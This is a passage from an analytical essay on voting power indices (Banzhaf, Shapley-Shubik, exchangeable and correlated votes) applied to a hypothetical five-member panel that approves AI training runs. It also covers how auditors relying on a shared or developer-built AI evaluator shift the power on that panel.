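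Leech shows that governments have confused a veto with control before. When officials were designing the International Monetary Fund in the 1940s, the United States had about a third of the votes and wanted major decisions to need four fifths, so that it could block them alone. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would hinder the United States just as much when it wanted changes. The United States got its way, and major decisions now need 85 percent of the votes. At that threshold, it can still block any of them alone, but its power to initiate action, like every other member's, is close to zero.

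G would be in a similar position on the panel. A government worried about a foreign rival might want a run to go ahead quickly, but its veto would not help if two auditors had doubts.

Whether a member's power is a power to block or to carry also depends on which decision counts as the action. Leech gives the example of a fire alarm, which anyone may set off, so everyone's power to initiate is 1 and nobody has much power to prevent it. If any one of the five panel members could halt a run in progress, halting would be the action, and each member's power to prevent a halt would be only 1/31. A developer might accept the panel's vote before training but strongly oppose letting a single member halt a run.

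### Influence or a prize

An auditor has half of D's power by one measure and two sevenths of it by the other, and specialists have argued for decades about which to believe. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that the two measures answer different questions. The Banzhaf measure is about influence over a result that affects everybody, however they voted, when each member votes on the merits of the proposal. The Shapley-Shubik index is about a member's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides among itself. Dividing a prize requires bargaining and binding agreements, which make no sense when votes are secret, but influence requires neither and so is unaffected by secrecy.

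On this account, the Banzhaf measure seems to suit the approval panel, because an auditor who voted no suffers with everyone else if a training run causes a disaster. The prize reading would fit better if auditors who voted yes shared in the profits, but then the panel would no longer be worth having.

Coleman had made a similar case against Shapley and Shubik. Leech describes the two main objections in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*. First, counting the orders in which members could join a coalition gives extra weight to very large and very small coalitions, for no obvious reason. Second, the index gives a win the value 1 and treats that value as something for the winners to share, but they cannot divide the consequences of passing a law at will.

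Defenders of the index can reply that real decisions often do form one supporter at a time. As Napel explains the original idea, the keenest members come forward first, and the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic of those whose support is needed, and so is in the best position to ask for changes. An approval panel could easily work like this if reviewers may attach conditions. Suppose that D, G and A1 are satisfied with a safety case, but A2 wants stronger protection against theft of the weights. If A3 is firmly opposed, D has to satisfy A2, whose power is then the ability to obtain better security rather than a share of the profits.

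But this ordering story gives little support for D's figure of 0.35. The index treats all 120 orders as equally likely, but a company that has applied for permission would nearly always come first. If D always comes first, it is never pivotal, and the index is 1/2 for G and 1/6 for each auditor, as when D's vote is fixed at yes. Felsenthal and Machover reject the ordering story altogether as a model of how coalitions form, quoting Shapley and Shubik's own warning that it was "just a convenient conceptual device".

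The remaining argument is from axioms, or conditions that a sensible index ought to meet. Napel lists four, and only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies them all. The first three are that members with the same role get the same power, null players get none, and the members' shares add up to 1. The fourth, called the transfer property, compares any two voting rules with two new ones made from them. Under one new rule, a coalition wins if it wins under both of the old rules, and under the other, it wins if it wins under either. The sum of a member's power under the two old rules must equal the sum under the two new ones.

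The first two conditions are hard to dispute. The Banzhaf measure meets those and the fourth, but not the third, which requires the members' values to add up to 1. That requirement is natural for shares of a prize, but much less so for chances of being critical, since two members can be critical in the same division. The conditions therefore don't settle the dispute between the two measures, because a reader who thinks of power as influence has no reason to accept the third.

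Petróczy and Csató also apply the Shapley-Shubik index to the Council of the European Union because they think its members' views are similar rather than independent, so if some states support a bill, others probably will too. In a probability model by the mathematician Philip Straffin, when voters share a leaning, each voter's probability of being critical equals its Shapley-Shubik index. If that model fits, the index measures influence even when there is no prize to divide. For a panel whose reviewers read much of the same evidence, this is a better argument than the one about dividing a prize.

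### What company shareholdings show

Researchers can rarely test a power index because they have no independent measure of power to compare it with. Leech found a partial exception in company ownership. A 1932 study of American corporations by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means concluded that an owner with about 20 percent of the shares often controls a company if the rest are widely scattered. The London Stock Exchange defined control as 30 percent of the votes. A good index should therefore be close to 1 for many such owners.

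Leech calculated both indices for 444 large British companies, none with a majority owner. In 19 of them, the largest shareholder owned more than 40 percent. The Banzhaf index, scaled to sum to 1 across shareholders, exceeded 0.95 for 18 of these 19 shareholders. The Shapley-Shubik index exceeded 0.9 for only three or four, depending on what Leech assumed about the many small holdings missing from the data.

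The largest shareholder of Sun Life had 22 percent and the next had less than 4 percent. At Liberty, the two largest shareholders had almost 23 percent each, so neither could easily dominate. The Shapley-Shubik index for the largest shareholder hardly differed between the two companies, at 0.28 for Sun Life and 0.25 for Liberty. The Banzhaf index was at least 0.98 for Sun Life and between 0.20 and 0.24 for Liberty. These Banzhaf results are much closer to what an investor would expect.

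This is good evidence against using the Shapley-Shubik index for companies, but weak evidence against using it for a panel of five. The Banzhaf result depends on having many small voters whose independent random votes nearly cancel out, which leaves the large owner to decide. In the 2026 study of the International Monetary Fund, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, a voter with 20 percent of the votes under simple majority has a Banzhaf share of 48 percent against 50 equal small voters, and of nearly 100 percent against 300. The voter's Shapley-Shubik index stays at about 25 percent throughout.

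Leech also assumed simple majority voting in every company, so the test includes no vetoes. With vetoes the pattern reverses, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives the panel's strongest members a larger share than the Banzhaf index does. D's Shapley-Shubik index is 0.35 and its Banzhaf share is 0.29.

The benchmark may also have favoured the Banzhaf index. Leech mentions that company meetings are often poorly attended. If the owners of only 40 percent of the shares vote, someone with 22 percent has a majority of the votes cast, and either index would be 1 for that shareholder. Some of the control that Berle and Means observed may have come from other owners not voting.

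*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment that was more favorable to the traditional measures. Supervised participants with blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms designed to leave vote trading as the main political force. Two standard indices reflected the blocks' power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. But auditors should not trade votes on safety cases, so the experiment is closer to dividing a prize than to the panel's work.

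### Power without preferences

A more basic objection applies to every measure calculated from the voting rule alone. *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999) argues that power indices either ignore members' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results. It also argues that no index can capture the power to set the agenda, which moves from one institution to another as European procedures change.

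D has that power on the training panel. It decides how large a run to propose and when to propose it, and it writes the safety case. If D knows that A1 and A2 care mostly about theft and A3 mostly about misuse by staff, it can spend its effort on security and do without A3's vote. G has the same index as D but no such opportunity.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that a constitution should not depend on the preferences of whoever is in office. Governments change, and two states opposed on fishing may be allies on the next question. Rules therefore have to be judged from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing principles without knowing one's own position. They also point out that complicated procedures can be built from simpler voting rules, so an index can cover more institutional detail than its critics suppose.

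This is a strong reply for a law on training runs, which might last for decades. In that time the government may change hands several times and an auditor may get new owners. If a drafter gave the auditors little power because the current ones are timid, the law would still give them little power when bolder ones arrived.

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) were not persuaded. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, they object to treating all possible states of the world as equally likely, which is how their opponents represent ignorance. They also take their opponents to have conceded that indices cannot include the structure of the European institutions, and they consider that enough to reject the whole approach.

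Napel and Widgrén (2005) take a more moderate position in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They accept that ordinary indices can be useful first approximations, and that a referendum with millions of voters leaves little room for strategy. But they think preferences matter when there are few players, the stakes are high and the players know a fair amount about each other, because what one player can achieve then depends on how the others will respond. An approval panel meets all three conditions, so an ordinary index is a poor guide to how it will decide a particular case.

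The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Felsenthal and Machover examined a "strategic" measure that others had proposed to replace the old indices. It calculates how close outcomes tend to be to each member's wishes. If nothing is known about those wishes and no outcome is favoured in advance, it equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. They conclude that a drafter should first calculate power under the voting rule alone, then add preferences when there is good information about them, to show the separate effects of the rule and the preferences.

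In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) use election results to argue against the coin-toss model. If people voted independently and at random, the typical percentage margin would halve with four times as many voters. In state votes for US president from 1960 to 2000, the fitted margin shrank by only about a fifth for the same increase. The likely reason is that opinion shifts across whole regions or the whole country at once. When Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from the data and shuffled congressional districts at random among the states, the margins behaved almost exactly as the coin-toss model predicts.

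They criticized the Banzhaf measure and its relatives. They set the Shapley-Shubik index aside as a measure of shares in a prize, so their results don't count directly against it. But Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, argue more broadly that power indices depend on a statistical model of how people vote, even when their inventors present them as pure definitions.

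Leech defends the coin tosses as representing members' rights rather than their behaviour, arguing that every combination of votes should count because every member is entitled to vote either way. In *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, Leech (2003) also rejects the charge that the whole method is "measurement without theory" and argues that it can reveal facts about voting systems that are not otherwise obvious.

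Gelman and colleagues answer the argument from rights well. Treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same rights and the same chance of voting yes, and still reflect that neighbours tend to vote alike. Gelman and colleagues do not object to judging a rule before anyone knows the cases, as long as the assumptions behind the judgement are realistic on average.

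That demand is fair for an approval panel, because nobody in 2026 can know whether the auditors of 2035 will be strict or lenient, and the rule should not depend on a guess. But if the procedure sends all three auditors the same evaluator's report, a drafter already knows that their votes will tend to be correlated, whoever the auditors are.

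## When correlated votes leave the index correct

The usual story behind the Shapley-Shubik index assumes that everyone votes yes. *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes Shapley and Shubik's request that readers picture "a group of individuals all willing to vote for some bill". Under this assumption, the clerk who calls the panel's members hears five yeses, and the only uncertainty is whose yes will be decisive. Luce and Raiffa criticized the assumption in *Games and Decisions* (1957). Their criticism matters more here than for most committees, because an approval panel exists in case somebody votes no.

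People still raise this objection. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, points out that some members may never agree to vote yes. Haimanko adds that a secret or simultaneous ballot has no order, and that in an open ballot members would compete for the best positions in the order. The first complaint has a good answer, although Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, remark that this answer is still not widely known.

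### A roll call in which members may say no

In the general roll call, which Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1960, a clerk calls the members one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each member can vote yes or no. The pivotal member is the first whose vote leaves only one outcome possible under the approval rule, whether that outcome is approval or refusal.

On the five-member panel, refusal becomes certain as soon as D, G or a second auditor says no. Suppose the clerk asks them in the order A1, D, A3, G, A2. If A1 says no, D says yes and A3 says no, then A3 is pivotal, and the clerk does not need to ask G or A2. If A3 says yes instead and G then says no, G is pivotal.

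This also partly answers Haimanko's other complaints. If the members vote by sealed ballot, the clerk can shuffle the ballots and open them one by one until the result is certain, so nobody can compete for a place in the order. The drawback is that "pivotal" then describes how votes are counted and no longer a process of persuasion.

The votes must also not depend on the order. If A2 copies A1 whenever A1 speaks first, the order changes the votes, and the results that follow do not apply.

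### One chance of yes for everybody

Mann and Shapley noticed that the index can be correct without unanimity. If each member independently votes yes with the same probability x, each member's chance of being pivotal equals its Shapley-Shubik index, whatever the value of x.

The original story is the case x = 1. At the other extreme, x = 0, everybody says no. An auditor then settles the refusal only if the first two members called are both auditors, which happens in 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10 of all orders. Each of the three auditors therefore gets 0.10, and D and G share the remaining 0.70, the same as when everybody says yes.

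Felsenthal and Machover gave the first explicit proof in 1996, using the axioms for the index because a direct count looked difficult. So a panel that refuses nearly everything has the same pivot probabilities as one that approves nearly everything, provided the members within each panel are equally strict. But this result assumes that members vote independently.

### Straffin's two theorems

Straffin's 1977 model, in which voters share a leaning, also connects the index with correlated votes, but without a clerk or an order. Straffin asked how likely a member is to be critical, and let each member's probability of voting yes vary from one proposal to the next. *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* (Leech 1989) sets out the two versions.

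Under the independence assumption, each member's probability is drawn separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A member's chance of being critical is then the Banzhaf measure. Under the homogeneity assumption, all members share one probability p, drawn the same way, and that chance is the Shapley-Shubik index.

The panel's own figures come out of this in a few lines. For a given p, D is critical if G and at least two auditors say yes, and A1 is critical if D and G say yes while A2 and A3 disagree:

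D: p × [3p²(1 − p) + p³] = 3p³ − 2p⁴

A1: p² × 2p(1 − p) = 2p³ − 2p⁴

With p fixed at one half, these equal 0.25 and 0.125, the Banzhaf measures. Averaged over p from 0 to 1, they equal 3/4 − 2/5 = 0.35 and 2/4 − 2/5 = 0.10, the Shapley-Shubik indices.

Homogeneous votes are correlated because a yes from one member suggests that p is high on this proposal, which makes a yes from the others more likely. *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote* (Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui, 2016) calculates that two members both say yes with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent votes, so ρ is 1/3 for every pair.

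Felsenthal and Machover accept that the index then measures influence, but they object that the model makes voters behave like "identical clones" and so cannot describe power before anything is known about the members. The objection is fair for a panel of a company, a government and three auditors, because the model assumes they all share one inclination.

Leech's second reservation is that the Shapley-Shubik index, as Straffin derives it, requires every value of p to be equally likely. Nobody could confirm this for a panel that has never met. The Banzhaf measure requires only that votes be independent and that each member's probability of voting yes average one half, however it varies around that average.

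### Exchangeable votes

The roll call requires only that votes be exchangeable, which is a much weaker condition. Votes are exchangeable if their joint probability depends only on how many members vote yes, not on which ones. The panel's 32 voting patterns fall into six groups by number of yes votes, from zero to five, with 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 patterns respectively. Exchangeability requires all patterns within a group to be equally likely, but it doesn't restrict how likely each group is.

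Independent votes with a common yes-probability are exchangeable, and so are Straffin's homogeneous votes. Hu's *An Asymmetric Shapley–Shubik Power Index* (2006) randomly divides voters into supporters and opponents, and extends the idea of a pivot to blocking. Kurz and Napel credit Hu with the combinatorial result that implies exchangeability is enough for the pivot probabilities to equal the Shapley–Shubik index, even if the votes are strongly correlated.

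*Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (Kurz, 2016) gives a counting proof that makes the reason easier to see. If the number of yes votes is fixed and every pattern with that number is equally likely, each member's pivot probability already equals its index.

Suppose exactly four members vote yes, and the lone no is equally likely to come from any of the five. If D or G votes no, that member is always pivotal. If an auditor votes no, the run still goes ahead, and the last of the other four members to be called is pivotal, so each of them has a 1/4 chance. D's probability of being pivotal is therefore 1/5 + 3/5 × 1/4 = 0.35. A1 can be pivotal only if the lone no comes from A2 or A3, so its probability is 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.10.

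The same calculation with two or three yes votes gives the same answer. An exchangeable vote amounts to a random draw from the six possible yes-vote totals. Each total gives 0.35 and 0.10, so any exchangeable vote does too.

If all five members follow the same evaluator's report with probability 0.8, as A1 and A2 did earlier, every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.64, but the pivot probabilities are the same as with no report. They stay the same even if all five always follow the report and ρ is 1.

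Negatively correlated votes can also leave the index correct. *The roll-call interpretation of the Shapley value with dependent cooperation* (Kurz and Napel, 2018), an earlier draft of the same work, describes a committee of three in which a proposal needs member 1 and at least one of the others. Exactly two members always vote yes, and each pair does so equally often, so ρ is −1/2. The pivot probabilities are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the index.

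The draft also suggests a shortcut through de Finetti's theorem, which treats exchangeable votes as independent votes with a common but unknown yes-probability. The theorem applies only to infinite sequences of votes. A common unknown probability also cannot produce negative correlation, so the shortcut does not cover the draft's own example. The main proof does not depend on the shortcut.

Everything above concerns a member's chance of being pivotal in a roll call. Exchangeability is not enough to make the index correct for a member's chance of being critical, as Hu (2018) shows in *A Theory of Dichotomous Valuation with Applications to Variable Selection*. The index gives that chance correctly only if each possible number of yes votes is equally likely, apart from an adjustment that cancels out.

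### Why everything turns on symmetry

Kurz and Napel prove that the pivot probabilities equal the index for every approval rule if and only if the votes are exchangeable.

Their proof starts from a theorem Shapley published in 1953. An approval rule can be written as a function v, with v(S) = 1 if S is a winning coalition and 0 otherwise. Shapley showed that only one way of assigning numbers to the members satisfies four conditions. Three are on Napel's list of axioms for the index: the numbers add up to 1 (efficiency), a null player gets 0, and members with the same role get the same number (symmetry). The fourth, linearity, replaces the transfer property. It requires a member's number for a weighted combination of rules, such as 2v + 3w, to be the same combination of its numbers for v and w.

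A combination such as 2v + 3w is a game in which coalitions earn different amounts rather than a voting rule, and Shapley's theorem also covers such games. The amount all the members earn together then replaces 1 in the efficiency condition.

Pivot probabilities meet three of these conditions however the votes are distributed. They add up to 1 because each roll call has exactly one pivotal member. A null player is never pivotal, so its probability is 0. Pivot probabilities are also linear in v. If member i votes yes, let Y be the set of members who have already voted yes. Then i is pivotal exactly when v(Y ∪ {i}) − v(Y) equals 1. If i votes no, let R be the set of members, including i, who had not voted no before i's turn. Then i is pivotal exactly when v(R) − v(R \ {i}) equals 1, where R \ {i} means R without i. Both expressions are differences between values of v, so they add when the rules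 are added.

The remaining condition is symmetry. Suppose i and j have the same role. If the votes are exchangeable, swapping both their places in the order and their votes produces a roll call exactly as likely as the original, with j pivotal wherever i was before. Their pivot probabilities must therefore be equal. All four conditions hold, so by Shapley's theorem the index remains correct.

The other direction is easiest to see with two members, A and B, who must both agree. If both say yes, the second to speak is pivotal, and if both say no, the first is. Because the order is random, A and B are equally likely to be pivotal in those cases. If only one says no, that member is pivotal in either order. A's pivot probability minus B's is therefore the probability that only A says no minus the probability that only B does. The index gives each member 1/2, so it is correct only if those two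 probabilities are equal.

For larger bodies, Kurz and Napel take the rules that require unanimous consent from some group containing both i and j. They combine these rules using weights that cancel everything except one pair of voting patterns, which differ only in whether i or j says yes. By symmetry, the two patterns must be equally likely. A chain of such swaps connects any two patterns with the same number of yes votes, so those patterns must be equally likely too.

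When votes are not exchangeable, the index can still be correct for a particular approval rule, but an analyst has to check that rule separately. For example, if G alone decided, G would always be pivotal, and no correlation could make the index wrong.

Their earlier draft gives an example where the index fails. In the committee of three, members 1 and 2 now always disagree, and the four remaining voting patterns are equally likely. The draft puts the pivot probabilities at 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8, but a recount gives 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Member 1 is always pivotal in the two patterns where it votes no, and half the time in the pattern where it and member 3 vote yes. Neither set of probabilities matches the index of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

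The theorem also requires each voter to have only two options. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) explains that with three or more levels, the roll call gives different results for different voting probabilities. The panel counts a missed deadline as a no, so it meets this condition. If the law let auditors abstain, or added a vote of "yes, with conditions" that had its own effect on the outcome, the pivot probabilities could depend on how often auditors used the extra option.

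### Correlation among only some members

Correlation therefore changes none of the figures if all five members share it equally, but it can change every figure if only some of them share it. Straffin had already seen that committees may divide in this way. Le Breton and colleagues quote his example of a plan for amending the Canadian constitution, in which British Columbia and Québec might act independently while the four Atlantic provinces judged amendments by common values.

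Suppose the three auditors always agree, perhaps because they all follow the same report, while D and G vote independently of them and of each other. D, G and the auditors as a group each say yes half the time. The auditors' votes are exchangeable among themselves, because swapping any two auditors doesn't change the probabilities. The votes of the whole panel aren't exchangeable, because D can be the only member to say no but an auditor such as A1 can't.

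There are eight equally likely patterns. G's chances are the same as D's with the first two columns swapped.

| D's vote | G's vote | Auditors' votes | Chance that D is pivotal | Chance for each auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | no | 0 | 1/3 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 1/2 | 1/6 |
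| yes | no | no | 0 | 1/6 |
| no | no | no | 0.35 | 0.10 |

D's chances add up to 2.7, and dividing by eight gives 0.3375. An auditor's chance is 0.1083. The auditors gain a little at the expense of D and G because unanimity affects refusals more than approvals. Compared with a two-to-one split, unanimity raises the probability that one of the auditors is pivotal from 0.458 to 0.575 when most of them say no, but lowers it only from 0.125 to 0.075 when most say yes.

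These changes are small for such an extreme case, and they are smaller when the correlation is weaker. If each pattern of auditors' votes is as likely as its opposite, an auditor's pivot probability is 0.10 + ρ/120, where ρ is the correlation. This is about 0.105 when ρ is 0.64.

The index is less accurate if only A1 and A2 always agree and A3 votes independently. With even votes again, the pivot probabilities are 83/240 (0.346) each for D and G, 61/480 (0.127) each for A1 and A2, and 13/240 (0.054) for A3. The index gives the three auditors equal power, but A1 and A2 are each pivotal more than twice as often as A3.

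A3's vote could change the result only if A1 and A2 disagreed. They never do, so A3's probability of being critical is zero.

A3 can still be pivotal because the roll call uses only the approval rule, and not the agreement between A1 and A2, to determine when the outcome is settled. Suppose A1 says no and the clerk calls A3 next. Under the rule, A2 and A3 could still both say yes, so the outcome is open. If A3 is the second auditor to say no, refusal becomes certain and A3 gets the credit, although A2 was bound to say no too. Refusals of this kind account for 0.048 of A3's 0.054. The rest comes from approvals in which A3 is the second auditor to say yes, before the clerk has called both A1 and A2.

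When the two auditors' votes have a correlation of 0.64, the figures lie between the extremes, at about 0.117 for A1 and A2 and 0.071 for A3.

Other departures from exchangeability matter more for D and G. In the next table, every vote not listed in the first column is independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

| How members vote | D | G | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any exchangeable votes | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
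| All three auditors always agree | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Only A1 and A2 always agree | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.054 |
| D and G always agree | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| D always says yes | 0.069 | 0.475 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

If D and G always agree, neither ever vetoes without the other. When both say no, at most one of them can be pivotal, and the auditors gain the voting power that D and G lose.

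The votes in the last row are uncorrelated, but they are not exchangeable, because exchangeable votes must have the same yes-probability and the developer's is far higher than its reviewers'. D's pivot probability therefore falls to a fifth of its index. This row is probably the most realistic in the table, and it suggests that an analyst should consider how likely the developer is to vote yes before considering correlation.

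A simple remedy is to fix D's vote at yes and apply the index to the other four members. Under this reduced rule, G gets 1/2 and each auditor gets 1/6. The roll call supports those figures if the votes of G and the three auditors are exchangeable.

### A test by swapping names

A reader can check for exchangeability without calculating any pivot probabilities. The votes are exchangeable if swapping any two members' votes in a voting pattern always gives an equally likely pattern. On the panel, the reader only needs to test four swaps (D with G, G with A1, A1 with A2, and A2 with A3), because any other rearrangement is a sequence of these.

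If A1 and A2 share an evaluator and A3 does not, the third swap passes but the fourth fails, because A1 and A2 are more likely to be the only two who refuse than A1 and A3 are. If all three auditors share the evaluator and G does not, swaps among the auditors pass, but swapping G with A1 fails because G is more likely than A1 to be the only member who refuses. If all five share it and follow it equally often, every swap passes, unless D votes yes whatever the report contains. The first swap then fails, because G can be the only member who refuses and D cannot.

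## What changes when some reviewers share an AI evaluator

Suppose A1 and A2 send every safety case to the same AI evaluator and always vote as it recommends. The approval rule stays the same, the evaluator has no vote, and either auditor could ignore its next report. But while both follow it, they vote as a bloc, and the result is the same as if one voter held both votes. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) treats blocs this way, replacing the members with one hypothetical member who has their combined weight.

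### Full reliance

The analyst can rewrite the rule with a single voter, E, in place of the auditors who follow the evaluator. If A1 and A2 follow it, E brings two auditors' votes or none. Those two votes are enough for approval if D and G also approve, but without them A3's single vote is not enough. A coalition therefore wins only if it contains D, G and E, and A3 is a null player. Each of D, G and E is pivotal when it comes last of the three, which happens in a third of all orders, so their indices are 1/3 each and A3's is 0.

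A3 is now the only auditor that forms its own view, and it has lost all its voting power. If A3 also followed the evaluator, the panel would approve the same runs.

The same method works for other patterns of reliance.

| Who always follows the evaluator | Smallest winning coalitions | Shapley-Shubik indices |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | D, G and any two auditors | D and G 0.35 each; auditors 0.10 each |
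| A1 and A2 | D, G and E | 1/3 each; A3 has 0 |
| All three auditors | D, G and E | 1/3 each |
| G and A1 | D, E and either A2 or A3 | D and E 5/12 each; A2 and A3 1/12 each |
| G and all three auditors | D and E | 1/2 each |
| A1 and A2, if approval needs all three auditors | D, G, E and A3 | 1/4 each |

In the last row, the law requires all three auditors to agree, so A3 keeps its veto. Its index rises from 0.20 to 0.25 because the number of necessary voters falls from five to four. The approval rule therefore determines whether sharing an evaluator removes an independent auditor's voting power or increases it.

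If G and all three auditors follow the evaluator, the outcome depends only on D and the evaluator. If D always votes yes, as an applicant realistically would, the evaluator has an index of 1 and decides alone, although the minutes would still record five votes.

These indices describe how the panel works while the auditors rely on the shared evaluator. They don't replace the indices of the legal rule, which would apply again as soon as the auditors resumed judging for themselves.

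### An evaluator built by the developer

The table treats E as a separate voter, which overstates the evaluator's independence if the developer built it and can determine its verdicts. D would then control the vote of every reviewer who follows the evaluator. If A1 and A2 follow it, only D and G have any voting power, with 1/2 each, and if G follows it too, D decides alone.

Felsenthal and Machover's *Annexations and Alliances* (2002) distinguishes blocs that one party imposes by annexation from blocs that members form voluntarily. Auditors who choose a developer's evaluator because it is cheap or good form a bloc voluntarily, but if the developer controls the evaluator's verdicts, the effect on the vote is the same as if the developer had annexed them.

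However, a developer can build an evaluator without controlling it. The developer might fix the evaluator's standards in advance, let outsiders run it, and accept a refusal it did not want. The evaluator would still be a separate voter. The question is harder if the developer never interferes but trained the evaluator with the same data and methods as its other models. The evaluator could then overlook the same dangers as the developer's own staff and approve for the same mistaken reasons. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate should calculate the indices twice, once with E as a separate voter and once with E's votes given to D. On a panel where A1 and A2 share the evaluator, D's index is 1/3 in the first calculation and 1/2 in the second.

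### Who holds a bloc's power

In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley-Shubik index to account for groups that form before the vote. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) explains that the method first divides power among the groups, treating each as a single member, and then divides each group's share among its members. According to *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices, the method assumes that other groups join a coalition all together or not at all, while the members of one's own group join one at a time.

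For the panel, this means counting only the 48 orders in which A1 and A2 are next to each other. D and G are each pivotal in 16 of them, A1 and A2 in 8 each, and A3 in none. The first stage gives the same result as the rewritten rule, with 1/3 each for D, G and the pair. The second stage splits the pair's share equally, giving each auditor 1/6, so by this measure both auditors have gained by sharing an evaluator.

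That second step doesn't suit auditors who follow a report. In 6 of A1's 8 orders, D, G and A3 have already said yes, and A1 completes the approval before the clerk calls A2. But if both auditors follow the same report, A2's yes is already certain. A1's earlier place would matter if it could break with A2 and bargain separately with A3. *Voting power and voting blocs* (Leech and Leech, 2006) also argues that dividing a bloc's Shapley-Shubik index by the number of its members is inappropriate. Here that division would give the same 1/6 as Owen's method. It is safer to use only Owen's first stage and assign the full 1/3 to the evaluator.

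*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) studies groups that vote among themselves first and then cast all their votes for the side that won the internal vote. Suppose nine people decide by majority and vote by tossing coins. Without blocs, each is critical with probability 0.273. If three form a bloc, that probability rises to 0.391 for each member and falls to 0.156 for each of the other six. If five form a bloc, each member is critical with probability 0.375 and the other four are never critical.

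Everybody therefore has a reason to join a bloc, but blocs reduce average voting power. If all nine people divide into three blocs of three, each has a voting power of 0.250, less than before the blocs formed. Gelman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players end up worse off when each makes the choice that is best individually.

On the training panel, a bloc of this kind would be harmless if all three auditors joined it. They would vote among themselves, and all three would then vote with the majority. Since the approval rule already requires a majority of the auditors, the panel would approve the same runs as before. Each auditor would still be able to affect the decision with probability 0.125, even though the bloc's own Banzhaf measure would be 0.25, less than the 0.375 sum of the auditors' separate measures. *Annexations and Alliances* makes the more general point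 that joining a bloc can benefit its members even if the bloc's power is less than the sum of their original powers.

Auditors who share an evaluator have no internal vote, so they do not get this benefit. *Measuring Power and Satisfaction in Societies with Opinion Leaders* (van den Brink, Rusinowska and Steffen, 2011) has a model closer to this situation. It separates voters' inclinations from their votes and asks whether a change of inclination would change the result. In a committee of three that decides by majority, if one member copies another, the leader's inclination settles the result in all eight combinations of inclinations. Neither the follower nor the independent third member can ever change it. If nobody copied anybody, each member could change the result in four of the eight combinations.

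With five members and one follower, the independent members keep some power. The leader's inclination is decisive in 24 of the 32 combinations, and the follower's is never decisive. Each of the three independent members is decisive in 8. If no one copied, every member would be decisive in 12. The leader therefore gains the 12 that the follower gives up, and each independent member loses 4 despite taking no part in the arrangement.

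A follower with several leaders can do better. Van den Brink and colleagues assume that such a follower votes against its own inclination only when all its leaders oppose it. With three leaders in the committee of five, every member returns to 12, because three leaders who agree already have a majority and the follower's switch doesn't change the result. An auditor who consulted several evaluators and changed its vote only when they all disagreed with it would also keep more of its own say, provided the evaluators were not copies of one another.

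### Partial reliance

Most auditors would probably follow an evaluator on some cases and overrule it on others. In the standard statistical model of this behaviour, an opinion leader without a vote announces a view, and each voter adopts it with a fixed probability and otherwise follows their own judgement. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) traces the model to *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989).

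The first example of correlated votes used this model, with A1 and A2 each following a report with probability 0.8 and otherwise tossing a coin. We now let that probability be any value λ. We also assume that the evaluator recommends approval half the time, and that D, G and A3 vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no.

The two auditors both follow the report with probability λ² and otherwise disagree half the time, so they disagree with probability (1 − λ²)/2. When votes are evenly balanced, their correlation ρ is the probability of agreeing minus the probability of disagreeing, which is λ². The probability that they disagree is therefore (1 − ρ)/2.

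A3 is critical when D and G both say yes, which has probability 1/4, and A1 and A2 disagree. Multiplying the two gives:

probability that A3 is critical = (1 − ρ)/8

Two other probabilities help show where A3's power goes. One is the chance that A1's own judgement decides the outcome. This happens when A1 uses its own judgement, which has probability 1 − λ, and its vote is critical. A2 and A3 still vote independently of each other, so they disagree half the time and A1's vote is critical with probability 1/8 at any level of reliance. The chance is therefore (1 − λ)/8 for A1, and the same for A2.

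The other is the chance that reversing the evaluator's verdict would reverse the outcome. This requires D and G to both say yes, which has probability 1/4. When they do, reversing the verdict always changes the outcome if A1 and A2 both follow it. If only one of them follows it, reversing it changes the outcome when the other and A3 disagree, which is half the time. The total probability is [λ² + λ(1 − λ)]/4 = λ/4.

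| ρ | λ | A1 and A2 disagree | A3 is critical | A1's own judgement decides | Evaluator's verdict decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.158 |
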